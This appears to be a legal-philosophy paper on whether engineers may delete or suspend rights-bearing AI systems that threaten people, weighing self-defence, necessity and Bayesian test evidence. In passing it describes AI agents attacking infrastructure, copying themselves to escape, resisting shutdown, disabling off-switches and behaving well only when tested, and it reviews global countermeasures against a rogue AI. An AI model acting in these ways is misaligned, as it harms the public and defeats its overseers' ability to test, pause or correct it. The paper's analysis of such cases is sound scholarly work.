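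Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, proposed judging the act that creates a danger separately from the act that responds to it. Suppose a man carelessly sets a hillside on fire and can save the village below only by burning his neighbour's vineyard as a firebreak. Burning the vineyard is right no matter who started the fire, so on Robinson's approach he has a defence for it. He is still answerable for starting the fire, and also for the loss of the vineyard if he was at fault for risking it when he started the fire. Larry Alexander (2013), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, agrees that a person can be to blame for creating a danger but not for how he responds to it. He sees no deep problem here and thinks the Code is nearly right on this.

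However, Christopher (2017) reports in *Exculpation as Inculpation* that criminal law mostly denies the defence to people who create the conditions for it, whereas most theorists would allow it and punish the earlier wrong. His example is a man who taunts another into attacking him so that he can kill in self-defence. DeGirolami (2009) argues that people who created the emergency purposely, knowingly or recklessly should be denied the choice-of-evils defence.

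There is good reason to deny a defence to a man who taunts someone into attacking him, because he is protecting only himself from a danger he sought out. Denying it to everyone who causes a danger can discourage them from rescuing others. Suppose a man carelessly starts a fire that threatens a village, and he can save the village by burning a vineyard. If he will go to prison for burning the vineyard, he has a reason to let the village burn. Yet the villagers did not start the fire, and they have the same claim to rescue whether or not he was careless. The same is true of Hugging Face and the people of a poisoned town. If an AI system were about to kill people and only its maker could stop it in time, the maker's negligence would be no reason to leave them unprotected and would, if anything, strengthen the maker's duty to step in.

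Bradley and Saad consider the claim that harming Emma prevents a greater evil, such as unsafe emulations disempowering humanity. They answer that people have committed many atrocities against outsiders in the name of a greater good, and that we rightly demand a great deal before we let anyone harm some people because it might benefit others. This is a reason to insist on strong evidence of danger, but it does not explain why the maker's fault should count against third parties when the evidence is strong.

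Their argument is stronger against a company that repeatedly creates dangerous systems and then deletes them. Each deletion might be justified because somebody was in danger by then, and a court that looked only at the deletions would acquit the company every time. Under Robinson's approach, a court can also consider the earlier decision to train the model. If managers knew then that they would probably have to destroy it, and had no good reason to take that risk, they could be guilty of recklessly causing its destruction even though the engineer who deleted it acted lawfully. A company that deliberately trained a protected model to attack someone, to get an excuse for ending an expensive obligation, would be guilty of purposely causing its destruction. Section 3.02(2) deals with such a company less well because it covers only recklessness and negligence.

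Robinson admits that his rules would be complicated and hard to prove, and that some remedies for this might be unconstitutional. Proof would be especially difficult at an AI company, because prosecutors would have to show what particular people had foreseen, perhaps months before the deletion. At OpenAI, some staff knew in May that agents were exchanging messages, others dismissed the alert in June, and the company says its incident-response leaders did not grasp in early July how significant the messages were.

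German law has simpler ways to hold a maker responsible for its fault without leaving the public unprotected. Under section 228 of the Civil Code, a person who destroys a dangerous thing keeps the defence even if she was to blame for the danger, but she must compensate the owner. If a rights-bearing AI system belonged to nobody, a legislature could direct the compensation to a fund for the care of other systems. German courts also restrict self-defence for people who wrongfully provoked an attack. They must retreat if they can and tolerate more harm before they strike back. A careless AI company might likewise have to close a profitable service or pay for years of secure storage before it could claim to have no alternative to deletion.

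Fault is also personal under section 3.02(2), which refers to the recklessness or negligence of the person who pleads the defence. An engineer who joined the company in July would not have trained any of the agents or ignored any of the warnings. If she deleted a model to save a town, her employer's mistakes should not count against her, though her managers could still be convicted because of them.

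## Suspension as the milder alternative: the Alexander and Simon proposal

An engineer who deletes a dangerous model would have to explain why she did not pause it instead, even if she had no part in creating the danger. Engineers can stop an AI system for a year and then restart it unharmed. Police can stun or handcuff a gunman, but they cannot suspend him in this way. Alexander and Simon build their proposal on this difference, arguing that people could recognise an AI system's right to continued existence and still switch it off, provided they kept everything needed to switch it on again.

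### The worry about the off-switch

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped to invent modern AI, told the Guardian that advanced models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that "giving them rights would mean we're not allowed to shut them down" (quoted in *We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights and Human Safety*, a 2026 blog post replying to him). *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*, a reply to an article he co-wrote, objects that refusing such rights is risky too, because a misaligned system might cooperate less if it had no protection, and a conscious system would suffer a serious wrong.

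Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, worries more about how the systems would behave. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he insists that AI systems are not conscious and argues that controlling one that thinks it has rights "may well be impossible". He asks readers to imagine the agents that attacked Hugging Face believing that their makers had unfairly imprisoned them. He also warns that nobody could reverse a decision to grant rights (The Tribune, *Will have disastrous impact on humanity*, 2026). In November he said that new evidence could change his mind about consciousness (Los Angeles Times, *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it*, 2026). But if consciousness began to emerge in training, he would want all AI development to stop until developers could design it out.

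Alexander and Simon cite a January 2026 Davos panel with the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the physicist Max Tegmark. The title they give for the panel describes granting robots rights and then making superintelligence as "the dumbest thing we've ever done in human history".

The proposal answers Bengio's objection better than Suleyman's, because Bengio's is about what the law would allow, and a statute that permits a pause does not make a model comply with one. Alexander and Simon reply that a system with a legal guarantee of being restored has less reason to resist. They cite the off-switch game, a mathematical model of a robot deciding whether to let a person turn it off. But the robot in that game has the same goals as its user and defers because it is unsure what they are, so the game is weak evidence about a system with goals of its own. A model whose goal is to poison a town tonight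 would lose its chance if paused, even if it were guaranteed to be restarted. Alexander and Simon also accept that courts might order retraining during the pause, which would give such a model another reason to resist.

### What a suspended system loses

Alexander and Simon suggest that the right to continued existence might cover a persistent state and a single identity, as well as protection from permanent deletion. Suspension that preserves the system's weights and state infringes none of these. It does restrict the system's liberty to act in the world, but governments often restrict human liberty to protect the public. Alexander and Simon therefore look to the law on quarantine, pre-trial detention and the involuntary commitment of mentally ill people, rather than the law on justifiable homicide. They compare a suspended system to a person in dreamless sleep, and add that the system,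 unlike a sleeping person, does not age.

This conclusion depends on how they define the right. They mention, without endorsing the idea, that it might also include access to energy, and cutting the power would plainly infringe such a right. *We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights and Human Safety* also defends suspension, but calls it "a severe violation of the AI's rights". Alexander and Simon also say that a suspended system gives up no future opportunities, which seems hasty. A man who woke unharmed from a thirty-year coma might find his parents dead and his profession gone. An AI system could similarly lose friends or unfinished work during a long suspension.

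These objections do not justify the engineer in deleting the system. Under the lesser-means test, suspension need only be milder than deletion, not harmless, and it clearly is milder, because a suspended system may run again.

Alexander and Simon discuss only what governments may do, but criminal law also has rules on confinement by private parties. Section 3.04(3) of the Model Penal Code lets a defender confine an attacker if the defender takes all reasonable measures to end the confinement as soon as she knows she safely can. In *B v Forsey* (1988), a Scottish case, the House of Lords accepted that a private person may detain a dangerous person of unsound mind if necessary. An engineer who paused a rights-bearing AI system and reported it at once would have a good defence under either rule, at least if the law treated the system as a person.

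### Why deletion would usually fail the test

If pausing the model would have protected the town just as well as erasing it, erasing it fails the lesser-means test and the engineer loses under either defence. Neither the number of people in danger nor the model's guilt changes this. She would lose even under section 32 of the German Criminal Code, which has no proportionality test.

Deletion stops an attack no faster than suspension does. A running model works from a copy of its weights in the computer's memory, so it can keep running after someone erases the files on disk. The engineer therefore has to stop the programs or cut the connection whether or not she deletes the files. Suppose she stopped the model at 9:04 and began erasing the backups at 9:14. By then the model could no longer send commands, so she would need a separate reason for the erasure.

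The law does not require perfect judgement from a defender. She need not rely on a milder method that may fail, and section 76 of the English act recognises that she may be unable to "weigh to a nicety" exactly what is necessary. This would protect an engineer who typed the wrong command in a panic, but it would hardly protect one who then deleted the backups one by one.

If the engineer pulls the plug, the weights survive on disk, but the model may lose whatever it held in working memory. If the law treated that memory as part of the model, she would have to show that she had no time to save it. This should be easy with commands about to go out, and pulling the plug is still much milder than erasing everything.

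Alexander and Simon reach a similar result through proportionality analysis, which in human-rights law requires using the least restrictive means that will achieve a legitimate aim. They think this test might not clearly favour deletion even when human lives are at risk, especially if nobody has yet been hurt and the danger is only a prediction. If a system had already done serious harm, they would allow deletion only as a punishment after a trial, under the standards that govern the death penalty. They also cite the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who would permit deleting a possible person only "in an emergency with other lives at stake", a condition that the engineer's case met until she stopped the model.

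### Whether keeping the model is practical

A milder alternative counts against a defendant only if she could have used it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers some evidence that developers can afford to keep models they no longer run. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to preserve the weights of all publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic retires old models because the cost of keeping them available to users grows roughly in line with their number, but it describes preserving the weights as a small, low-cost step. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process.

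Alexander and Simon consider Anthropic's promise a proof of concept, although they say that data storage is far from trivially cheap. They mention only the welfare reason for it, which Anthropic calls the most speculative of its four reasons. Another reason is safety, because some Claude models took misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.

As of October 2026, the terms fall short of what Alexander and Simon mean by suspension. They cover weights but do not mention running state, so an agent that had built up memories over months of work could lose them. They also leave out experimental models that the company has neither released nor used much, and a new danger might first appear in one of these. *Model weight preservation* calls the promise a welcome precedent but doubts that it does much directly for the models. That doubt seems justified if a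 model's identity lies partly in its memories.

None of this helps an engineer who erased everything. She only had to store the model until a court or regulator could decide what to do with it. She could argue that storage was impractical if the disks were full and the attack was still going on, but not if the attack had stopped and she had a spare drive and time to copy the model.

### Stored weights that someone may steal or restart

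A suspended model is safe only while it stays suspended. A thief might copy the weights and run them elsewhere, or a manager might restart the model because customers are complaining. Deletion removes both dangers for good if it reaches every copy, so the engineer could argue that suspension was not an equally effective alternative.

She would have to show more than the possibility of theft, since someone could steal almost anything. A court would want evidence that a particular person was likely to get the weights and run them, that this would endanger people, and that better storage would not prevent it. She could move the files to a machine with no network connection, encrypt them, and divide the key among several custodians so that no thief or manager could restart the model alone. Anthropic says its compliance framework for California's law covers how it protects model weights, so a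 large developer could hardly claim to be unaware of the problem.

If a thief was already copying the files, deletion would usually come too late or be unnecessary, because erasing the original does not remove a copy that has already been taken, and unplugging the machine is enough to stop the theft while the copying is still in progress.

The engineer would also have trouble pleading self-defence, because a stored model does nothing and it is the thief who plans to misuse it. If kidnappers seize a chemist to make him build a bomb, the police may not shoot the chemist to deprive them of his skills. If the model had earlier tried to poison the town, it would be less innocent than the chemist, but that attack would be over. The engineer would probably have to plead necessity instead, by showing that the theft was about to succeed and that only erasure could prevent a disaster.

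A determined manager is a more realistic threat, because he may have access to the model's files. To justify deleting the model, the employee would have to show that he would restart it in its dangerous state and that neither a regulator nor a court could stop him in time. Even then, she could take the milder step of locking him out of the files. That might breach her employment contract or the law on computer misuse, but a judge would more readily excuse her for withholding a password for a weekend than for destroying a person.

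### Copies out of reach

If the model has copied itself to servers around the world, nobody can pause every copy from one place. That does not justify deleting the copy in the company's own data centre, because pausing that copy stops it just as well and deleting it has no effect on the others. To justify deleting the escaped copies, the engineer would have to show that they were dangerous, that nobody could pause them where they were running, and that her method of deletion could reach them.

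The copy at home may even help her. If the law protected the weights as a single rights-holder, she could erase every escaped copy and still only suspend the system, as long as she kept one copy in storage. This would not work if each copy had its own right, because the escaped copies might have memories that the stored one lacked. Alexander and Simon deliberately avoid assuming that a system remains the same one when it moves to another server. A legislature would have to decide the point, and until it did, keeping one copy would be safest for a defender.

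In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) assumes that a hostile AI system has spread or will soon spread worldwide and presents an imminent and catastrophic threat. He examines three responses that the United States might be able to carry out quickly on its own.

- Specialised AI tools could fight the escaped system. A "hunter/killer" AI would break into the computers where it was running and remove it, while other programs could multiply and use up the computing power it needed. The hunter would need considerable freedom to defeat a capable opponent, and Vermeer thinks this may be incompatible with keeping it under human control. Its advantage is that people could give it whole data centres to work with.
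- A government could shut down much of the internet. Thirteen root servers support the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and nine of their twelve operators have headquarters in the United States. If all thirteen stopped, most name lookups would probably fail after a day, but a clever AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important undersea cables would disrupt most traffic. None of this would destroy the copies.
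- Nuclear warheads detonated in space could produce electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Covering the contiguous United States at high strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Ordinary buildings would protect many computers, and other nuclear powers might think that an attack on them had begun.

Vermeer concludes that the three extreme responses are unlikely to be reliable and that the world needs to prevent such a crisis. He said in Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work. His paper leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, but he thinks they would probably be better where officials can identify specific targets. A defender who chose an extreme response would therefore have to show why local measures were not enough.

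### When the defence harms the public

Self-defence gives the defender a right only against the attacker, so it cannot justify shutting down the internet, however dangerous the AI system is. Vermeer notes that industrial plants, banks, traffic control and emergency services all depend on the internet. A patient who dies because a hospital has lost its systems is a bystander, like the person beside the trolley in Otsuka's example, and whoever ordered the shutdown would have to plead necessity for the harm to her.

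The hunter AI would need both defences. Self-defence could cover deleting the hostile copies if the law treated them as persons. But the hunter would also have to break into the computers of people who did not know their machines were infected, and necessity would have to cover any damage to those owners. That should not be difficult if the damage was some lost files and the alternative was mass death.

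Necessity would be much harder to establish for the pulse. Vermeer says the pulse must disrupt the AI system's plans more than it harms people's ability to survive and fight back, a practical condition much like the Model Penal Code's weighing of harms. He thinks nobody could know how much damage it would do to electronics without trying it. A defendant could hardly call the attack necessary if the AI system might survive in shielded computers while the public lost its electricity. The pulse might also destroy harmless AI systems that had rights. The German judges who struck down the law on hijacked airliners might object to a shutdown that was certain to kill hospital patients.

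Escaped copies also complicate the lesser-means test, because the mildest response for the AI system may do the most harm to other people. Shutting down the internet would leave the copies in existence, whereas a hunter AI would destroy them. A defender does not have to spare an attacker at the expense of bystanders. A man who can stop a gunman only by shooting him or by driving a bus into a crowd should shoot him. If a hunter AI would work and the only alternative was a shutdown that endangered hospitals, deletion would pass the lesser-means test. This is the strongest case for deletion that remains once suspension is considered, although it depends on a tool that Vermeer considers speculative.

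Government officials, not an engineer, would make these choices. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the president's senior national-security advisers and recommended a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such officials would need legal authority as well as a defence.

### Suspension without end

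Alexander and Simon admit that a suspension is equivalent to deletion if it becomes permanent. They propose regular reviews at which the government would have to justify keeping the system off, perhaps by showing that no recent technique could correct the system's goals without harming its autonomy. They also suggest that governments might have to pay for research into such techniques.

An engineer might use their admission to argue that deleting the model took nothing from it, because nobody would ever have dared to restart it. She would have to prove that no later discovery or change of policy could have brought it back, which she could not have known when she erased it. The argument is also weak in principle, because killing a prisoner who will never leave his cell is still murder.

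An engineer who pauses a model would face a different problem if the pause lasted for years. Under the Code's rule on confinement, she must take reasonable measures to end it once she knows she can do so safely. If she has reported the suspension and handed the files to people who can review it, she has probably done enough. Managers who then kept the model suspended because a review would be expensive could not rely on the emergency that justified her decision. They would have to show that the model was still dangerous.

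The company might also go bankrupt, and a promise like Anthropic's lasts only as long as the company does. A liquidator who wiped the drives to sell them could not plead self-defence, because a model in storage is not attacking anyone. To plead necessity, the liquidator would have to show that keeping the drives would cause more harm than destroying the model, and the creditors' loss of the money from selling a few drives would not be enough.

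## A model that may be misaligned: how probable must the danger be?

The engineer at the water plant can point to draft commands, but someone else deciding whether to delete an AI system with rights might have only a failed safety test and a suspicion that the system's goals are not what its makers intended. If she can pause the model while testing continues, she has no reason to delete it on suspicion. But a pause may be impossible, for instance because the model is spreading to machines where the only way to stop it is to erase it. The law would then have to settle how likely the danger must be before she may destroy a system that could be harmless.

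### What a failed test shows

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 20,000 protected models, and 2 per cent of them, or 400, are dangerous, meaning they have goals that could lead them to kill people. The other 19,600 are safe. A test flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and, by mistake, 5 per cent of safe ones. It therefore flags 360 dangerous models and 980 safe ones, so only about 27 per cent of the 1,340 flagged models are dangerous.

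Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer for a single model:

P(dangerous, given a flag) = (0.02 × 0.90) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.018 ÷ 0.067 ≈ 0.27

Most of the models flagged in the example are safe, because the test wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe models and safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. An engineer who has heard that the test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models may mistake that figure for the probability that a flagged model is dangerous.

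The answer also depends heavily on the starting figure of 2 per cent, and nobody knows the corresponding figure for real models. If only one model in a thousand were dangerous, the probability that a flagged model was dangerous would be below 2 per cent. If one in ten were dangerous, it would be about 67 per cent. Two expert witnesses who agreed about everything the test had measured could therefore still disagree about whether this model was probably dangerous.

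### A second test of the same model

Suppose the engineer runs a second test with the same error rates, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's. It flags 324 of the 360 dangerous models that failed the first test and 49 of the 980 safe ones. A model that has failed both tests is dangerous with a probability of 324 ÷ 373, or about 87 per cent. Each test is 18 times as likely to flag a dangerous model as a safe one, so each independent flag multiplies the odds of danger by 18.

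Two tests of one model are often not independent. Both may contain the same ambiguous instruction, which a safe model misreads twice. The same people may have written both tests, or the same AI may have graded them. If the second test flagged exactly the same models as the first, the probability would stay at 27 per cent. If it still caught 324 of the dangerous models but repeated half of the first test's false alarms, the probability would rise only to about 40 per cent.

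Passing two tests can mislead in the same way, because a dangerous model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will pass both. A third test of the same kind will not expose it. The engineer would learn more from different evidence, such as logs of the model's ordinary work.

### Weighing expected deaths

One possible rule multiplies the harm by its probability. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, q the chance that a dangerous model kills, H the number of deaths if it does, and D the loss to the system from deletion, measured in human deaths. The engineer may delete the model if

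p × q × H > D

Suppose that a dangerous model has a one-in-ten chance of killing 1,000 people (q = 0.1, H = 1,000), and that the law counts deleting an AI system as equal to one human death (D = 1). A dangerous model then kills 100 people on average, and the rule permits deletion whenever p, the probability that the model is dangerous, is above 1 per cent. At that threshold, people would delete 99 harmless systems for each dangerous one. Only one in ten dangerous models would have killed anybody, so 999 of every 1,000 deletions would prevent no deaths.

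| What the engineer knows (invented figures) | Chance that the model is dangerous | Chance that it will kill | Expected deaths | Safe models deleted for each dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It passed one test | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.2 | 466 |
| Nobody has tested it | 2% | 0.2% | 2 | 49 |
| It failed one test | 27% | 2.7% | 27 | 2.7 |
| It failed two independent tests | 87% | 8.7% | 87 | 0.15 |
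| It is certainly dangerous | 100% | 10% | 100 | 0 |

With these figures, the rule would let the engineer delete an untested model, because its expected death toll of two exceeds the loss of one system. If she had time to test it, the lesser-means requirement should bar her from deleting it untested. Testing all 20,000 models would spare 18,620 safe ones and miss 40 dangerous ones. The expected death toll from a model that passed would be less than the loss of one system, so the rule would favour keeping it.

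The value of D matters as much as any measurement, and a court could not determine it by experiment. If the law valued an AI system at 50 human deaths, the threshold would be 50 per cent, and one failed test would not be enough to justify deletion. If it valued the system at more than 100, the rule would forbid deleting even a model that was certainly dangerous.

### Believing that an attack will come

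A stricter rule would require the engineer to believe that the model is going to attack. If believing something means thinking it more likely than not, no test result in the example could satisfy this rule. A model that fails two independent tests is probably dangerous, but the chance that it will ever kill anyone is still below 9 per cent. She would need evidence of what this particular model is about to do, such as the draft commands.

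The law of self-defence uses a rule of this second kind, and most American states also require the defender's belief to be reasonable. The best-known case on what counts as reasonable arose from a shooting on the New York subway in December 1984. Bernhard Goetz was carrying an unlicensed pistol when one or two of a group of four young men approached him and one said "give me five dollars". None of them showed a weapon. Goetz stood up and fired four shots, wounding three of them. He then fired again at the fourth, Darryl Cabey, who was now sitting on a bench, and severed his spinal cord. Goetz told the police he had been certain none of the four had a gun, but had feared being maimed. He had been injured in a mugging a few years earlier.

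In *People v Goetz*, a prosecutor told the grand jurors to consider whether Goetz had behaved like a reasonable man in his situation. Two lower courts dismissed most of the charges over this instruction because they thought the statute required only that his beliefs seem reasonable to him. New York's highest court reinstated the charges. Writing for the court, Wachtler (1986) said the lower courts' reading would let people set their own standards for using force, and would let someone with delusions kill with impunity. Under the court's test, the belief can be mistaken, but a reasonable person in the defendant's circumstances must have been able to hold it. Those circumstances include what he knew about the others, the physical attributes of everyone involved, and past experiences that gave him a reasonable basis for his fear. A jury later acquitted Goetz of the shootings and convicted him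 only of a gun offence. In *People v Damanski*, a later New York appeal court called the test well settled.

Wachtler did not say how probable an attack must be, but he quoted an older ruling that "mere fear or fancy or remote hearsay information" is not enough. A careful test report is better evidence than that, and an engineer could add her experience with earlier models that failed the same test and went on to cause harm. But a report showing a 27 per cent chance of danger does not give her the required belief that the model will attack. English law would not help her either. It accepts an honest belief even if it is unreasonable, but she honestly believes only that the model might attack.

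As a result, an engineer who works out the probability correctly and says so in court loses the defence. But a colleague might make the common mistake of reading a 90 per cent detection rate as a 90 per cent chance of danger. If she also assumes that a dangerous model will attack, she will believe that an attack is coming, which in England would satisfy the requirement of belief. In New York the jury would have to decide whether a reasonable person could have made her mistake. Many educated people do make it, so she might succeed.

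Self-defence law avoids some of these difficulties by looking at what the attacker does. New York's statute permits deadly force against someone the defender reasonably believes is committing a robbery, if the force is necessary. The defender does not have to believe that the robber will probably kill her. Bolinger (2017), in *Reasonable mistakes and regulative norms*, describes Edmund Joubran, a shop clerk who shot one of two men robbing him at gunpoint. The gun turned out to be a realistic toy. An AI statute could likewise list acts that justify deletion, such as taking over a waterworks' controls without permission. A poor test score would not be on such a list, because the model has not yet done anything to anyone.

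Necessity can accommodate probabilities more easily than self-defence can. The Model Penal Code's section on choice of evils requires a belief that the act is necessary to avoid a "harm or evil", and a 2.7 per cent chance that a thousand people will die is arguably an evil in itself. Criminal law already treats such risks as evils by punishing reckless endangerment. Section 34 of the German Criminal Code is more explicit, requiring judges to weigh the degree of danger to each interest as well as the interests themselves. An engineer who relied on a failed test would therefore do better to plead necessity than self-defence, although she would still have to show that the danger was present. A judge who followed the Israeli ruling on interrogation would reject her plea, because that ruling required certainty that the bomb would explode.

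### For and against multiplying by probability

A rule based only on belief does not account for the size of the harm. It would permit deletion to prevent one death that was 51 per cent likely, but forbid it to prevent a million deaths that were 49 per cent likely. People don't plan for floods or reactor accidents this way. Each of the 1,340 models that failed one test is probably safe, so a regulator who applied the rule to them separately would delete none, although 360 would be dangerous and would be expected to kill about 36,000 people.

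Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* raises a related objection to moral theories that forbid certain acts except when the risk of wrongdoing is below a fixed level. Any particular level seems arbitrary, and a fixed level gives odd results when decisions come in groups. Suppose the law allowed an engineer to delete any model that was at least 80 per cent likely to be dangerous, and ten models each met that standard by failing two independent tests. She could delete each of them. But there is about a 76 per cent chance that at least one of the ten is harmless, so the chance that all ten are dangerous is only about 24 per cent.

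Vallentyne (2011), in *Enforcement Rights Against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion*, bases his theory of defensive rights on expected harm. He counts an act with a 30 per cent chance of doing you ten units of harm and a 70 per cent chance of doing five as imposing 6.5 units. He permits force if it reduces the harm you can expect, if it is proportionate, and if no equally effective alternative would be better for the other person without being worse for you. He does not allow such force against bystanders, but he does allow it against people who are not responsible for the danger they pose, which would cover a model whose makers had trained it into harmful goals.

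However, Vallentyne means objective probabilities, the real propensities of things to happen, not the defender's estimates. A safe model that failed a test by mistake has little or no propensity to kill anyone, so his principle would give the engineer no right to delete it, however alarming the report was. She could use the principle to work out what she was entitled to do only if she already knew what the model was like. A court that wants to judge her on what she could have known needs a different principle.

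In *Subjective proportionality*, Tomlin (2019) notes that writers on self-defence often assume defenders know what threat they face, though real defenders never do. He argues that it is a mistake simply to compare expected harm with expected good using the defender's own estimates, and that judging proportionality under uncertainty needs a more sophisticated method. The deletion rule gives reason to agree, because it treats deletion as equally bad whether the model is 98 per cent likely to be harmless or almost certainly a killer, and so gives no separate weight to the risk of destroying an innocent system.

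Lazar (2017) explains in *Risky Killing* why probability should carry some weight. He imagines Allie, a demolition worker, who hears on the radio that a sniper in her building is shooting at a crowd. Through a telescope she sees a man who appears to be aiming a rifle. She is 99 per cent sure that he is the sniper, so she blows up the building and kills him, but he was holding a camera with a long lens. In another version, the radio does not say where the shots are coming from and she has no telescope. She can only dimly see the man and thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that he is the sniper, but she kills him anyway.

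Allie kills an innocent man in both versions, but Lazar thinks she wrongs him more gravely in the second. She shows less respect for his life by acting on such a small chance that he is guilty, and she makes his survival depend more on luck. He adds that the wrong grows faster as the victim's innocence becomes more likely. Some people would say that Allie is only more to blame in the second version and that the killing is equally wrong in both. Lazar answers that a person can do wrong without being to blame. If someone had secretly drugged Allie to make her reckless, she might be blameless, but she would have treated her victim with the same disrespect.

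Lazar gives no formula, but an invented one shows how his view could change the result. Suppose the moral weight against deletion is 1 + 100 × (1 − p)². The second term is a penalty that grows faster and faster as the model's innocence becomes more likely. If the model has failed one test, the weight against deletion is about 54 and the expected deaths are 27, so the engineer is not permitted to delete it. If it has failed two independent tests, the weight falls to about 3 and the expected deaths rise to 87, so she is permitted to. The second test therefore changes the verdict, which it did not do under the simple rule.

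A penalty like this cannot restrain someone who fears a large enough disaster. If H is the whole human population, about eight billion people, the original rule allows deletion when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds one in 800 million. Making D a thousand times larger raises the threshold only to about one in 800,000. Nobody can measure such small probabilities, so the result would depend on how the engineer chose to describe the worst case.

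Lazar (2018), in *In dubious battle*, nevertheless prefers decision theory, which weighs outcomes by their probability, to a fixed standard for killing, such as the criminal courts' proof beyond reasonable doubt. He thinks a fixed standard faces insurmountable obstacles. He may be right about moral theory, but a criminal statute has to give ordinary people fair warning. A statute that told the engineer to multiply three guesses and compare the result with the value of an AI person would give her very little warning.

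### Whether a harmless model has a complaint

Suppose the engineer reasonably deletes a model that was in fact safe. She may deserve no punishment, but she may still have wronged the model. If she did, she has at most an excuse, and others could lawfully have stopped her.

Kimberly Ferzan, whose defence of the imminence rule would make the engineer wait for a real attack, also takes a strict view of mistakes. As McMahan describes it, a person is liable to defensive force only if he is in fact culpable, so a defender who reasonably but wrongly believes him culpable has an excuse but no justification. Ferzan (2016), in *Forfeiture and Self-Defense*, adds that an aggressor loses his protection only against people who know that they must use force. An engineer who deletes a model after one failed test does not know that she must, so on Ferzan's view she would lack the usual justification even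 if the model turned out to be dangerous.

In *The Bluff* (2017), Ferzan makes an exception for bluffers, arguing that someone who culpably makes another person believe in a threat can lose rights even though no threat exists. A model that falsely told its operators it had poisoned the water, in order to extort something from them, might fall under this exception. A model that threatened a fictional character in what it took for a role-playing exercise would not, because it never meant to frighten anyone. In *Mistaken Defense and the Unbundling of Rights*, Clark (2025) considers people who look dangerous but are not, such as a man bluffing with an unloaded gun. He separates losing a right from losing what usually comes with it, such as the standing to complain or to claim compensation. Losing these accompaniments would matter less for a deleted model than for a human who survives, since nobody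 would be left to compensate.

Bolinger (2020), in *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense*, thinks mistaken self-defence sometimes wrongs nobody. In one of her cases, Alex follows Dahlia down a dark street, stops when she stops, and then rushes at her in an alley. He only wants to scare her. Dahlia tasers him, and most people think he has no grounds for complaint. In another case, an extraordinarily reliable source tells a dignitary that a certain man is an assassin who will kill her unless she disables him first. When he comes up to shake her hand, she tasers him, but the source was wrong. Most people think she has seriously wronged him, although her evidence may have been better than Dahlia's.

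A high probability therefore cannot be what makes a mistake reasonable in this sense. Bolinger argues that a community has to share out fairly the risks of being attacked and of being harmed by someone else's mistake. If each person decides when to strike, those who care little about harming the innocent will strike early and be safer, while others bear more of the risk. She proposes that a defender may rely on certain publicly known signals of aggression, such as pointing a weapon at somebody, provided everyone can avoid giving them without undue sacrifice. The defender must also have looked for better evidence if they could do so without unreasonable effort or risk, and must know of nothing that undermines the signal.

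The requirement that people be able to avoid giving the signal rules out much statistical evidence. In another of Bolinger's cases, a woman at a cash machine knows that robberies in the area are statistically most likely to involve black men, and she tasers a black man who runs in from the rain and reaches for his wallet. Even if the statistics were accurate, he could not have avoided matching them. Deleting a model because most models from the same developer had proved dangerous would be similarly unfair, since the model could not have avoided coming from that developer.

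A failed test falls somewhere between Alex's behaviour and the report about Alishan. If the suspicion comes from a scan of the model's internal workings, the model did nothing to cause it, and its position is close to Alishan's. If the model disabled its off-switch during the test, its own act caused the suspicion, but it would still have a complaint unless it knew that this could lead to its deletion and could have refrained. A legislature that favoured Bolinger's approach could require developers to tell protected models which acts would expose them to deletion. This would be fair to safe models, but dangerous models could use the same information to avoid detection during testing.

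### Using the same rule on many systems

Engineers would make decisions like this repeatedly, and a safe model would risk a false alarm each time. If a company tested a safe model every month with the invented 5 per cent error rate, and the errors were independent, the model would have a 46 per cent chance of failing at least once within a year. A company that deleted every model after its first failure would therefore destroy nearly half of its safe models each year, despite their right to continued existence.

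Bayes' rule does not support such a policy, because passed tests are evidence as well as failed ones. One failure among twelve independent tests would be very strong evidence that the model was safe. An engineer who kept testing until the model failed, and then showed the court only that last result, would be hiding most of what she knew. The law could guard against this by requiring companies to record every test before seeing its outcome.

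The case for some kind of discounting is also stronger when the decision is repeated. A regulator responsible for thousands of systems can predict roughly how many disasters a lenient policy would allow, even if she doesn't know which systems would cause them. This gives her a reason to act that the engineer with one suspicious model lacks. But the models she deletes by mistake would bear all the harm of a strict policy, while humans would get the benefit. People accept the risk of dying in road accidents partly because most of them also travel by road. A protected model gets no comparable benefit from the deletion of other models.

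The expected-harm rule is better suited to deciding which models a regulator should test, restrict or pause, because those measures are reversible and do little harm to a safe model. Whether criminal law permits a deletion should depend on evidence about the particular system. The prosecutor in Goetz's case told the grand jurors to consider the defence separately for each charge, and an engineer who deleted ten models should likewise have to justify each deletion.

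### How well tests work on real models

Since 2025, researchers have published many experiments in which models misbehaved. These experiments are much better for eliciting alarming behaviour than for measuring the error rates needed to apply Bayes' rule.

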